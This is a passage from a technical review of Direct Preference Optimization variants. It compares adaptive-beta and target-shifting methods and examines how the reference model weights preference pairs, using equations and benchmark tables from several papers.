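Here h is the reward model's margin for the pair, which is positive when the reward model gives the higher score to the response labeled as preferred. The coefficient c is greater than 1 when |h| is less than a threshold τ, and less than 1 when |h| is greater than τ. If h is −τ or lower, the weight is 1.

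Rho describes this as amplifying subtle preferences and damping obvious ones, but it also seems to correct labels. With c = 4, a pair with h = 2 has a weight of 1.13, while a pair with h = −2 has a weight of 0.003. Pairs whose labels conflict moderately with the reward model therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

The damping of obvious pairs is weaker than the paper implies. For a pair with a large h, it lowers the optimal βΔ by at most about log 2, or 0.69, because a strongly disputed label keeps its full weight.

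Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries, choosing the best β for each method from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Gemini 3 Flash compared the methods' summaries of 1,000 posts, and Rho counted a win only if Gemini gave the same verdict with the two summaries in reverse order. Margin Adaptive DPO's win rate against DPO was 31 to 35 percentage points higher than its loss rate, depending on the sampling temperature. Against β-DPO, the gap was 2 to 11 points.

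An ablation tested the two halves of the method separately, comparing each version with the untrained model. The version that only amplifies subtle preferences had a net win rate of 80 to 83 points, while the version that only damps obvious ones reached 48 to 52 and DPO reached 42 to 45. This fits the view that most of the benefit comes from using the reward model to assess doubtful labels. DPO trained on a dataset without the disputed pairs would be a useful comparison. Rho lists as a limitation that its results cover one model family and one task.

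### Deciding beta before training

He and colleagues set each pair's β before training starts. Their method, SP²DPO, asks language models to rate how large the difference between the responses is and how confident they are that the label is right, each from 0 to 1. It then sets

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × difference × confidence.

A pair with a clear factual error and ratings of 0.9 and 0.9 gets a β of about 0.25, while a pair with a minor difference in style and ratings of 0.2 and 0.5 gets 0.057. The models also record the type of difference, such as safety or style, but the formula doesn't use it. By default, three models each rate every pair under three prompts, or about 540,000 ratings for the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs.

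SP²DPO and β-DPO both use a large β when the preferred and rejected responses differ greatly. He and colleagues want SP²DPO to enforce clear preferences strongly, while Wu, Xie and colleagues want β-DPO to update the model cautiously. A large β can do both because it strengthens the first updates on a pair, and the loss on that pair then saturates at a smaller margin.

He et al. compared SP²DPO with the best of three constant β values (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and with a random β between 0.03 and 0.3 for each pair. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

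| Model | Best constant β (%) | Random β (%) | SP²DPO, default (%) | SP²DPO, best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | no result | no result | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default version never beat the best constant beta. The best version beat it on two models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, but He and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose that version from many combinations of rating model and prompt. The constants they tried were also well above the 0.01 to 0.04 range that worked best in most earlier sweeps, so a fuller search might have widened the constant's lead.

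The default beat random values on all three models with results for both, which suggests that the ratings carry some useful information. But the random values may have had a different average. Shuffling the SP²DPO values among the pairs would keep the average and range the same, which would isolate the effect of the ratings.

### Shifting the target instead of scaling beta

Some methods leave β alone and change how large a lead the chosen response should have. In general form, the loss becomes

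L = −log σ(βΔ − t),

where t is the target for that pair. The gradient is the same as it would be at a margin t/β smaller, so the pair takes longer to saturate. With β = 0.1 and t = 1, saturation comes 10 nats later. A larger β also strengthens the first steps without limit, while a target can at most double them.

AlphaDPO, a later method from several of the β-DPO researchers, applies such a target to SimPO's length-normalized probabilities. The target is a constant plus a multiple of the pair's current margin relative to the reference, so it changes as the policy learns, and a pair with a wider margin gets a higher target. He and colleagues contrast this changing target with their own β values, which stay fixed during training, and suggest that one could combine the two.

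Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, raise the target for the opposite kind of pair. Their method, RMiPO, builds on SimPO and uses no reference model. It scores a response by its pointwise mutual information with the prompt, log π_θ(y | x) − log π_θ(y), which measures how much the prompt raises the response's probability. This should discount stock phrases that are likely after any prompt. If D is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the target is

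t = t_min + (t_max − t_min) × exp(−max(0, D)).

A pair with D at or below zero gets the highest target. At D = 1 the target is 37% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, and at D = 3 it is 5% of the way. Mutual information summed over whole responses could easily differ by more than 3 nats, so in practice most pairs may get a target close to the minimum or the maximum. Liao and colleagues report better benchmark results than existing methods with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 15% to 20% lower training costs.

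Their argument for leaving β alone, that it only rescales the gradient and doesn't move the point where training settles, is less convincing. For given targets, the policy's length-normalized log-probability gap enters the loss only as a product with β. If labelers disagree about a pair, halving β therefore doubles the gap at which the average loss is lowest.

### Control of KL or reweighting of examples?

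At the start of training, a per-pair β acts like an example weight, so doubling it doubles the pair's gradient. As the margin grows, doubling β increases the gradient by less and eventually reduces it. At a margin of 5, the gradient with β = 0.2 is 1.4 times the gradient with β = 0.1, and at a margin of 20 it is 0.3 times.

He and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights can reproduce this change. Their proof doesn't cover weights that vary with the margin, which could reproduce the change exactly. So it seems fair to describe per-pair β as reweighting that changes during training.

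In theory, varying β can also control the KL divergence. The derivation of DPO still works if β depends only on the prompt, because the term that cancels is also specific to the prompt. SP²DPO meets this condition if each prompt has just one pair. In β-DPO and ε-DPO, β depends on the current policy, so training doesn't optimize one fixed objective with a KL penalty. A pair's β also affects the policy on other prompts through the shared parameters, so it can't set the KL for its own prompt independently.

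### New settings and tuned baselines

These methods promise to reduce the need for tuning, but they all add settings of their own.

| Method | What it adjusts | Signal | Added settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | β per batch | Implicit-reward margin | α, rate of the moving average, share of pairs kept |
| ε-DPO | β per pair and the baseline | Effect of a small change in β | ε |
| Margin Adaptive DPO | Weight of each pair | Reward model | Four parameters of the weight, plus the reward model |
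| SP²DPO | β per pair | Ratings by language models | Lowest and highest β, choice of raters and prompts |
| AlphaDPO | Target per pair | Margin relative to the reference | Constant part and multiplier of the target |
| RMiPO | Target per pair | Mutual information | Lowest and highest target |

ε-DPO adds the fewest, and it needs no extra pass through either model. It does need the reference model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every position, whereas DPO needs only one log-probability per response. Computing the reference's output in advance, a common way to save memory, therefore takes far more storage.

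Baselines vary so much between papers that small gains are hard to trust. β-DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.0% with plain DPO to 23.6%. But plain DPO scored 26.8% in the SimPO results that Lee and colleagues used, although Wu, Xie and colleagues say they followed the same settings. Differences in evaluation may explain part of the gap, but tuning a constant β better might have raised the win rate more than β-DPO did.

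Rho's comparison comes closest to an independent replication of β-DPO. In that experiment, Margin Adaptive DPO beat DPO by much more than it beat β-DPO, so β-DPO probably did better than DPO, even with β tuned for both. The result doesn't separate the effect of changing β from the effect of filtering. Lee and colleagues copied β-DPO's scores from the original paper, so their comparison isn't a replication.

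ε-DPO's β may end far below its starting value, so the most informative baseline would be a constant β, tuned over values below 0.01 along with the learning rate. Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 barely improved Qwen2.5-7B, which is some reason to doubt that a smaller constant alone would match ε-DPO. But they used a different model, tested only one smaller value, and didn't lower β gradually.

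## How does the reference model decide which pairs the policy learns from?

Even with a constant β, the DPO loss sets a different target for each preference pair. The relative probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses determine this target, and the pair's weight in training depends on how far the policy is from it. When the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the loss can become small while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

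Two papers try to fix this. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits the reference's influence on such pairs. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference with a model that has already trained on the data. Both report better chat scores, but neither rules out that a better β would have produced the same gains.

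### A target and a weight for every pair

With Δ_θ as the policy's own log-probability gap, the DPO loss on a pair becomes

L = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)),

and the shrinking factor in its gradient, which acts as the pair's weight, is

w = σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

The reference is frozen, so Δ_ref is constant for each pair. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls it a "per-example constant offset". *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a lower bound that the policy's gap should exceed, but this is loose because the loss falls smoothly as the gap grows, without an abrupt change at Δ_ref.

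The table shows three pairs with β = 0.1.

| Δ_ref | Weight when the policy equals the reference | Weight when Δ_θ = 0 | Loss when Δ_θ = 0 | Δ_θ needed for an implied probability of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 42 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 22 |
| −20 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2 |

In a standard run, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. After that, the weight depends only on how far the policy has moved on the pair. If the policy's gap is zero on both pairs, it has lost 20 nats on the +20 pair and gained 20 on the −20 pair, so the loss weights the +20 pair about seven times as heavily.

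Suppose training has raised the policy's gap on the −20 pair from −20 to −5. The margin is now 15, the loss has fallen to 0.20 and the weight to 0.18. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, with an 82% probability that the chosen response is preferred. But the policy is still about 148 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

Reference margins of this size are realistic. Kim and colleagues measured an average margin of −38.6 on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, using an SFT model with 10.7 billion parameters. The weight drops less when β is smaller. With β = 0.01, the −20 pair still has a weight of 0.45 when the policy's margin reaches zero.

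### Is the small loss a mistake?

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(−βΔ_ref). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.127 for the pair with a reference margin of −20 and 0.0067 for a pair with a margin of −50. In a run with Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest.

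Part of this is what the RLHF objective asks for. If a share α of labelers prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy's gap is

Δ_θ = Δ_ref + (1/β) log(α/(1 − α)).

With α = 80% and β = 0.1, the second term is 13.9, so the optimal gap for the −20 pair is −6.1. Even a perfectly trained policy would favor the rejected response, because the KL penalty outweighs a preference of that strength. With β = 0.01, the optimal gap would be about +119.

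However, real models fall well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly trained Zephyr-7B would correctly rank between 90% and 100% of the pairs in one dataset, depending on β. The actual model correctly ranked 42%.

The reference margin Δ_ref can also be negative because the chosen response is long, rather than because of an error about quality. Long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, and people often prefer them. Length differences are large in UltraFeedback, where Pan and colleagues found that the shorter response in a pair is on average 46.5% shorter than the other. In many pairs, length may be the main reason Δ_ref is negative.

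Correcting more rankings doesn't always help either. The degenerate Tülu model, for example, had high ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but win rate later fell while accuracy kept rising. They saw a similar pattern when they multiplied the reference term by factors from 0 to 2. The two measures agreed best when the reference had a strong influence.

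### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues call the loss of gradient on a wrongly ranked pair "premature satisfaction". Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces any negative reference margin with zero:

L = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − max{0, Δ_ref})).

(They shorten the name to HyPO, but it has nothing to do with the method of that name from Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty.)

Only the −20 pair in the table changes. Its starting weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and falls back to 0.5 only when the policy makes the two responses equally likely. An implied probability of 90% now requires a gap of 22 instead of 2. The change takes one line of code and adds almost no training time.

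A better reference model alone wouldn't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref on UltraFeedback with a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO, and it was still negative for about 45% of the pairs. They didn't correct for length, which may account for some of those pairs.

In their best-controlled experiment, they trained one model with DPO and another with Hybrid-DPO. Both started from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model and used that model as the reference, with β = 0.01 and the same learning rate. They also trained a model using DPO with an added supervised loss on the chosen response.

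| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Pairs the policy ranks correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| Hybrid-DPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

This is reasonable evidence that the clip helps at β = 0.01, but premature satisfaction is less clearly the reason. The clip raises the starting weight of the −20 pair only from 0.5 to 0.55. A starting weight of 0.88 requires a reference margin of about −200, and margins that wide probably come mostly from pairs in which the chosen response is much longer. At this β, the clip may therefore work largely by pushing the policy harder toward long answers.

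The full method's results fit this suspicion. The method uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts a constant of 10 from the margin, which raises the target for every pair.

| Model | Length-controlled, DPO (%) | Length-controlled, full method (%) | Raw, DPO (%) | Raw, full method (%) | Arena-Hard, DPO (%) | Arena-Hard, full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 22.6 | 32.8 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 7.9 | 13.9 |
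| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 | 38.9 | 31.4 | 47.9 | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 24.3 | 34.7 | 21.9 | 33.6 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 | 49.5 | 41.3 | 46.2 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

For Mistral-7B Instruct, the raw win rate rose by 16.5 points but the length-controlled rate rose by only 3.8, which suggests that its answers became much longer. Llama-3-8B Instruct shows the opposite pattern, so length can't explain all the gains. The full method had higher length-controlled win rates than SimPO on all four models, by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

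Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. This average includes large percentage gains from low starting scores, such as the rise from 7.9% to 13.9% on Arena-Hard. It also reflects the other two changes as well as the clip. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the two Llama models' scores by an average of 8.9 points, and the clip alone accounted for 4.7 of them.

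The gains also appeared on another dataset, HelpSteer2, and with two other models, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. However, on the math benchmark GSM8K, the full method scored below the starting model in all four main settings and below DPO in three of them. Llama-3-8B Instruct's score fell from 74.8% to 70.3% with the full method and to 73.5% with DPO.

### Training twice with Pre-DPO

Pan and colleagues call the reference model a "data weight adjuster" because it affects the gradient only through the weight w. They object that useful and unhelpful pairs start with the same weight, and that the reference restricts the policy more as training continues.

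Pre-DPO trains the SFT model once with DPO or SimPO and keeps the result as a guide. It then goes back to the original SFT model and trains it with DPO on the same data, using the guide as the frozen reference. The policy and the reference now differ from the first step, so the starting weight of a pair is

w = σ(β(Δ_guide − Δ_SFT)).

This weight is above 0.5 if the first run widened the gap in favor of the chosen response, and below 0.5 if it narrowed the gap. Pairs that the model learned easily the first time therefore get more weight than pairs that it failed to learn or that conflicted with the rest of the data.

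The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO (%) | Pre-DPO with DPO guide (%) | SimPO (%) | Pre-DPO with SimPO guide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Pre-DPO scored higher than its guide in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, it scored higher in seven of eight. Answer lengths changed little. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, but their consistency makes a real effect likely.

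Pre-DPO requires two training runs, so Pan and colleagues also trained models with DPO for two epochs, using the SFT model as the reference. The win rate was 11.0% for Llama-3.2-3B Base and 35.2% for the Instruct version, both lower than with Pre-DPO. Extra training at the same settings therefore doesn't explain the gain, although a β chosen for one epoch may be too small for two.

In another test, they split UltraFeedback randomly into halves A and B and trained a guide on each. A policy trained on A scored 13.9% with the guide from A, 12.9% with the guide from B and 11.6% with plain DPO. A policy trained on B scored 14.1% with the guide from B, 13.8% with the guide from A and 13.9% with plain DPO. They conclude that a guide works best on data it has already seen. But plain DPO differed by 2.3 points between the two random halves, so differences of one point or less between guides don't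 establish this.

Kim and colleagues had warned against using a reference that has trained on the same pairs. In their experiments, such a model had an average gap of +84 on UltraFeedback, compared with −39 for the SFT model, and they interpret this increase as overfitting. If a Pre-DPO guide had moved that far, the average loss would start above 12 at β = 0.1, and most pairs would have a weight near 1. The weights would then start almost as uniform as in standard DPO, and would separate only as the policy's gaps approached the guide's. Pre-DPO's results suggest that a guide trained on the same data can still be useful, but its effect on the weights depends heavily on the length of the first run.

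### The two methods treat hard pairs differently

Hybrid-DPO depends only on whether the original reference favors the rejected response, while Pre-DPO depends on whether training could change that. The next table shows starting weights at β = 0.1 for the −20 pair under three possible outcomes of the first run. Its last column clips the guide's margin at zero, as Yuan and colleagues do in their full method, but omits their added constant.

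| Guide's gap after the first run | DPO | Hybrid-DPO | Pre-DPO | Pre-DPO with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (learned) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| −18 (barely changed) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| −30 (moved the wrong way) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Clipping cancels Pre-DPO's reduction in weight for pairs that the guide failed to learn. This helps if the label is right and the first training run was too short, because the pair should then get more weight. But if the label is wrong, clipping makes the policy learn the mistake, a risk that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test their SimPO-trained reference without the clip. That test would amount to Pre-DPO and would show whether clipping still helps when the reference has been trained with SimPO.

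Some evidence favors giving hard pairs less weight. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs by their loss under models trained on other parts of the data. Four models trained with DPO did better without the hardest pairs. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so mislabeling was probably not the main reason these pairs hurt training. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model.

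*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by changing the weights directly. Reducing the weight of wrongly ranked pairs raised Llama-3-8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7%, while emphasizing those pairs gave worse results than DPO. The comparison isn't even, because the version that emphasized wrong pairs changed the weights far more. The 6.5-point gain is surprising, because in the successful version a pair with an implied probability of 10% still kept 79% of its DPO gradient and a pair at 50% kept 93%.

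These results don't directly contradict Hybrid-DPO, because both papers measure difficulty by the implicit reward. When the policy's gap is zero, the implicit reward ranks the +20 pair wrongly and the −20 pair correctly. FocalPO would therefore reduce the weight of the +20 pair, which Hybrid-DPO leaves unchanged. A pair can also have a negative reference margin and still be easy to learn.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the policy's own gap instead. It adds a penalty on the response that the reference model generates by always choosing the most likely next token. The penalty applies only while the policy still favors the rejected response, whereas Hybrid-DPO's clip stays in place for the whole run.

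### Would a different beta do the same?

Yuan and colleagues tried only two values of β, 0.01 and 0.1, and chose between them by validation loss, which is unreliable for comparing different values of β. Their controlled comparison used only 0.01. A smaller β also keeps the gradient on a wrongly ranked pair from fading, so DPO at 0.005 would have been an informative baseline. Lowering β would still differ from the clip because it affects every pair, not only those with a negative reference margin.

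Pan and colleagues tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 for both DPO and Pre-DPO, then tuned the learning rate for the best two. DPO did best with β between 0.005 and 0.05, and Pre-DPO with β between 0.05 and 0.2. A larger β probably suits Pre-DPO because it makes the pairs' weights more unequal. If the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 30 higher under the guiding reference model than under the policy, the pair's starting weight is 0.57 with β = 0.01 and 0.95 with β = 0.1.

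The larger β doesn't mean that Pre-DPO stays closer to the SFT model. If both runs reached their exact optima for the same reward, the first would multiply the SFT model's probabilities by exp(r/β₁) and the second would multiply the result by exp(r/β₂). This is the optimum of a single DPO run with

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂.

For Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, the best β values were 0.01 and 0.05, equivalent to a single β of 0.0083. Pre-DPO had also tested plain DPO at 0.005 and 0.01, on either side of that value, so the gain probably isn't due to a better optimum. It could come from how the new weights direct a run that stops early, as Pre-DPO suggests.

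For Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, both β values were 0.05, equivalent to 0.025 in plain DPO. The search included no values between 0.01 and 0.05, so plain DPO was never tested near 0.025. This model also had the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 from a DPO guide. For both Base models, plain DPO did best at 0.005, the lowest value in the search, so an even smaller β might have narrowed the gap between plain DPO and DPO with a guide.

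Neither paper plots quality against realized KL. Both methods can move the policy farther from the SFT model than DPO does at the same β, so part of their advantage could come from the extra distance.

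## Does a different or stronger reference model help?

A stronger reference model helps in some cases, but the evidence is limited. In the most detailed test, one 7B model gained 4 points on AlpacaEval 2 from a stronger reference but still scored slightly below that reference. Three other pairings of model and reference gained less than a point or scored lower than before. Using several references at once hasn't clearly beaten using one. The default reference, a frozen copy of the starting model, is therefore still a sensible choice.

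### The default and what it costs

Many people who run DPO never choose a reference model. In Hugging Face's TRL, the default reference is the policy as it was before DPO began. EasyDeL, another training library, also defaults to the model's own state.

Keeping a 7-billion-parameter reference model in memory takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. But a frozen reference contributes only one log-probability per response, so you can compute these numbers before training and then unload the model. For 60,000 pairs, the 120,000 numbers fit in half a megabyte. Both libraries offer this option, but TRL doesn't allow it with streamed datasets or when the reference changes during training.

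LoRA training can also avoid the second copy, because switching off the added matrices restores the original model. This can go wrong if the SFT stage also used LoRA and nobody merged its matrices into the weights. Switching off all the matrices then gives the base model from before SFT, so unless the software keeps the SFT matrices separately, the loss compares the policy with the base model instead of the SFT model it started from.

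### When training starts from a different model

Pairs start with unequal weights when the reference isn't the starting model. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports that models from different families can differ by hundreds of nats in the log-probability they assign to the same text.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 100 nats larger under the reference model than under the policy. The loss on that pair starts at 10, and the pair's gradient weight is almost 1. If the reference's gap is instead 100 nats smaller, the loss and the weight both start near 0.00005. Training would then concentrate on some pairs and ignore others because of how two unrelated models happen to score text.

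Le and colleagues saw losses of this size when they trained a Llama-2 chat model with a Mistral model as an added reference. The loss rose as high as 10 and occasionally to infinity. The trained model ranked 45% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54% for ordinary DPO. An added reference from the Llama family caused no such instability.

### Training without a reference

If a mismatched reference can do this much damage, one option is to train without a reference. Liu and colleagues tested this on the Mistral-7B SFT model from their β sweep, comparing standard DPO with two alternatives and tuning β for each.

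The first alternative uses β log π_θ(y | x) as the implicit reward, with no reference. The second keeps a reference but doesn't condition it on the prompt, so the reward is β log(π_θ(y | x)/p(y)), where p(y) is the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio measures how likely the prompt is given the response, up to a factor that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

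| Method | Best β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Pairs the policy ranks correctly (%) | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before training | – | 7.57 | 43.5 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5 | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7 | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2 | 389 |

DPO scored 2.6 points higher than the variant whose reference model doesn't see the prompt, and 3.4 points higher than the variant with no reference model. Each method was run only once, so the order of the two variants is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the much longer outputs without a reference model.

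In the version without a reference, β sets the strength of a reward for entropy. Liu and colleagues prove that this version corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. If a reference gives every response the same probability, the policy's KL divergence from it is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so removing the reference has the same effect as using a uniform one. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/β), with no reference term to favor fluent text.

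A model that fully optimized this objective at β = 100 would produce nearly random strings of tokens, because such a large β makes almost all responses equally likely. The trained model still wrote readable answers, so the objective's optimum can't explain why β = 100 worked best. Saturation is a likelier explanation. At β = 100, the gradient on a pair falls to about 1% of its starting size once the chosen response leads by 0.05 nats. Training therefore corrects wrongly ordered pairs and barely changes the rest, which also fits the high ranking accuracy.

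The long outputs probably result from removing the reference margin, which normally cancels much of the effect of length. If the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and each token has a log-probability of about −1, the policy's log-probability is about 100 nats lower for the chosen response. The reference has the same gap, so in DPO the margin starts at zero. Without a reference, the policy has to close the 100-nat gap to make the two responses equally likely, and it can do this by making long text more likely in general.

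Liu and colleagues' measurements of the end-of-sequence token are consistent with this. The model trained without a reference gave that token more extreme probabilities than the DPO model did, but its probabilities differed less between chosen and rejected responses.

Methods without a reference model usually add another restraint, such as SimPO's length normalization or ORPO's supervised loss on the chosen responses. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), SimPO's divergence from the starting model was 82 times that of DPO with a frozen reference. SimPO has often outscored DPO, so greater divergence doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

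The reference may matter less when the policy generated both responses. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) finds that reference margins on UltraFeedback prompts are closer to zero and vary less when the model regenerates the responses, and argues that one can then drop the reference. If every reference margin were zero, the losses with and without a reference would be identical. But individual pairs can still have large margins when the average is near zero, for example when the two responses differ in length.

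### How good does the reference have to be?

As shown earlier, even the optimal policy can favor the rejected response if the reference leans towards it strongly enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that this happens unless

Δ_ref > −(r_w − r_l)/β.

A better reference and a smaller β are therefore partly interchangeable ways to get the ranking right.

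Yang and colleagues go further and claim that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives when a pair violates the condition, which seems too strong. The derivation of DPO uses only the difference between the policy's gap and the reference's, so both methods have the same optimum even when that optimum favors the rejected response. Yang and colleagues also report that AlpacaEval 2 scores fell when they deliberately corrupted the reference. This supports avoiding a bad reference, but it doesn't show that a reference better than the SFT model would help.

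### Swapping in a stronger reference

To test this, Liu and colleagues kept Mistral-7B and Tülu-2-7B as the starting models and replaced the reference with either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2 on its own, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40%. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

| β | Mistral with Mistral-Instruct (%) | Mistral with Llama-3-70B (%) | Tülu with Mistral-Instruct (%) | Tülu with Llama-3-70B (%) |
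|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 | 13.29 | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 9.59 | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 | 10.99 | degenerate output | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | 15.37 | degenerate output | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate output | 3.29 |
| Best with SFT model as reference | 16.25 | 16.25 | 10.46 | 10.46 |

Mistral improved by 4 points with Mistral-Instruct as the reference but not with the much stronger Llama-3-70B. Tülu improved by 0.7 points with Llama-3-70B, but with Mistral-Instruct it stayed below its SFT score of 8.50%. The best β for both combinations that helped was 1.

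The choice of reference made less difference to Mistral at small β. Scores with the three references ranged from 15.37% to 17.18% at β = 0.01, and from 10.99% to 19.58% at β = 0.1. The loss multiplies the reference margin by β, so a 50-nat difference between two references' margins changes βΔ by 5 at β = 0.1 but only by 0.5 at β = 0.01. Someone who trains at a β near 0.01 may therefore gain little from a different reference.

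Llama-3 and Tülu split text into different tokens, but this didn't prevent training, because the standard loss needs only the log-probability of each whole response. Methods that mix the two models' predictions at every token, such as DeRa and ε-DPO, couldn't directly use models that tokenize text differently.

### Compatibility or copying?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. Mistral-Instruct and the Mistral SFT model come from the same base model, and Tülu comes from Llama 2, an earlier generation of the Llama family.

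This is plausible, but four pairings are too few to establish it. One of the two successes is a gain of 0.7 points in single runs, which could easily be noise. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B also differ in size, tokenizer and training data, so they are only loosely compatible. Liu and colleagues say the field needs better ways to measure similarity and note that the KL between two models is hard to estimate. An easier check would be to compare how closely the two models' log-probability gaps agree across the preference pairs.

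Mistral's score rose clearly, from 7.57% to 18.74%, but the gain may come mostly from copying the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to its reference, so if the reference is a different model from the starting one, the policy moves towards it. At β = 10, the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses needs to be only 0.22 nats wider than the reference's for an implied preference probability of 90%. The reference therefore largely determines how strongly the policy favors the response that the labels mark as preferred.

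The policy's best score, 20.25%, was also slightly below the reference's 20.55%. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so anyone with access to the reference could have used it or trained it further. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B reached 26.8%, although with different preference data. A large reference would be more useful if a small policy could learn its strengths, but the models trained against Llama-3-70B scored far below that model's 34.40%.

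One could separate copying from preference learning by fine-tuning the Mistral SFT model on answers written by Mistral-Instruct and comparing the result with DPO. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

An appendix to their paper tests a reference that shares everything with the starting model except the DPO training. They took the best Mistral DPO model, which scored 16.24% in that test, and used it as the reference for a new run from the original SFT model. The new model scored 16.75% at β = 1 and between 14.80% and 15.20% at the four other values. A gain of 0.5 points is probably noise. By the formula for two successive runs given earlier, β values of 0.01 and 1 are equivalent to a single β of 0.0099, so one would expect almost no change at the optimum. (Pre-DPO, from Pan and colleagues, uses the same setup and found larger gains.)

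### Several references at once

One way to avoid choosing a reference is to combine several. Le and colleagues start from the RLHF objective with a separate KL penalty for each reference π_k:

expected reward − β × Σ α_k KL(π_θ ‖ π_k),

where the weights α_k add up to 1. They consider an exact solution difficult and instead optimize a lower bound on this objective. The solution has the usual form, with a combined reference

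π̃(y | x) = 1/Σ(α_k/π_k(y | x)),

which is a weighted harmonic mean of the references' probabilities. Their method, Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO), is DPO with π̃ in place of π_ref, and it requires only the trained policy when generating text.

DPO with multiple reference models has an exact solution. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) describe a result by Aminian and colleagues in which the combined reference is a weighted geometric mean of the individual models. Its normalizing constant depends only on the prompt and so cancels in the DPO loss, which makes the combined reference margin the weighted average of the individual margins.

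The two means can give very different results. In this example, both references have a weight of 0.5.

| Reference | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Reference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −50 | −60 | +10 |
| Second | −80 | −70 | −10 |
| Geometric mean, before normalizing | −65 | −65 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | −79.3 | −69.3 | −10 |

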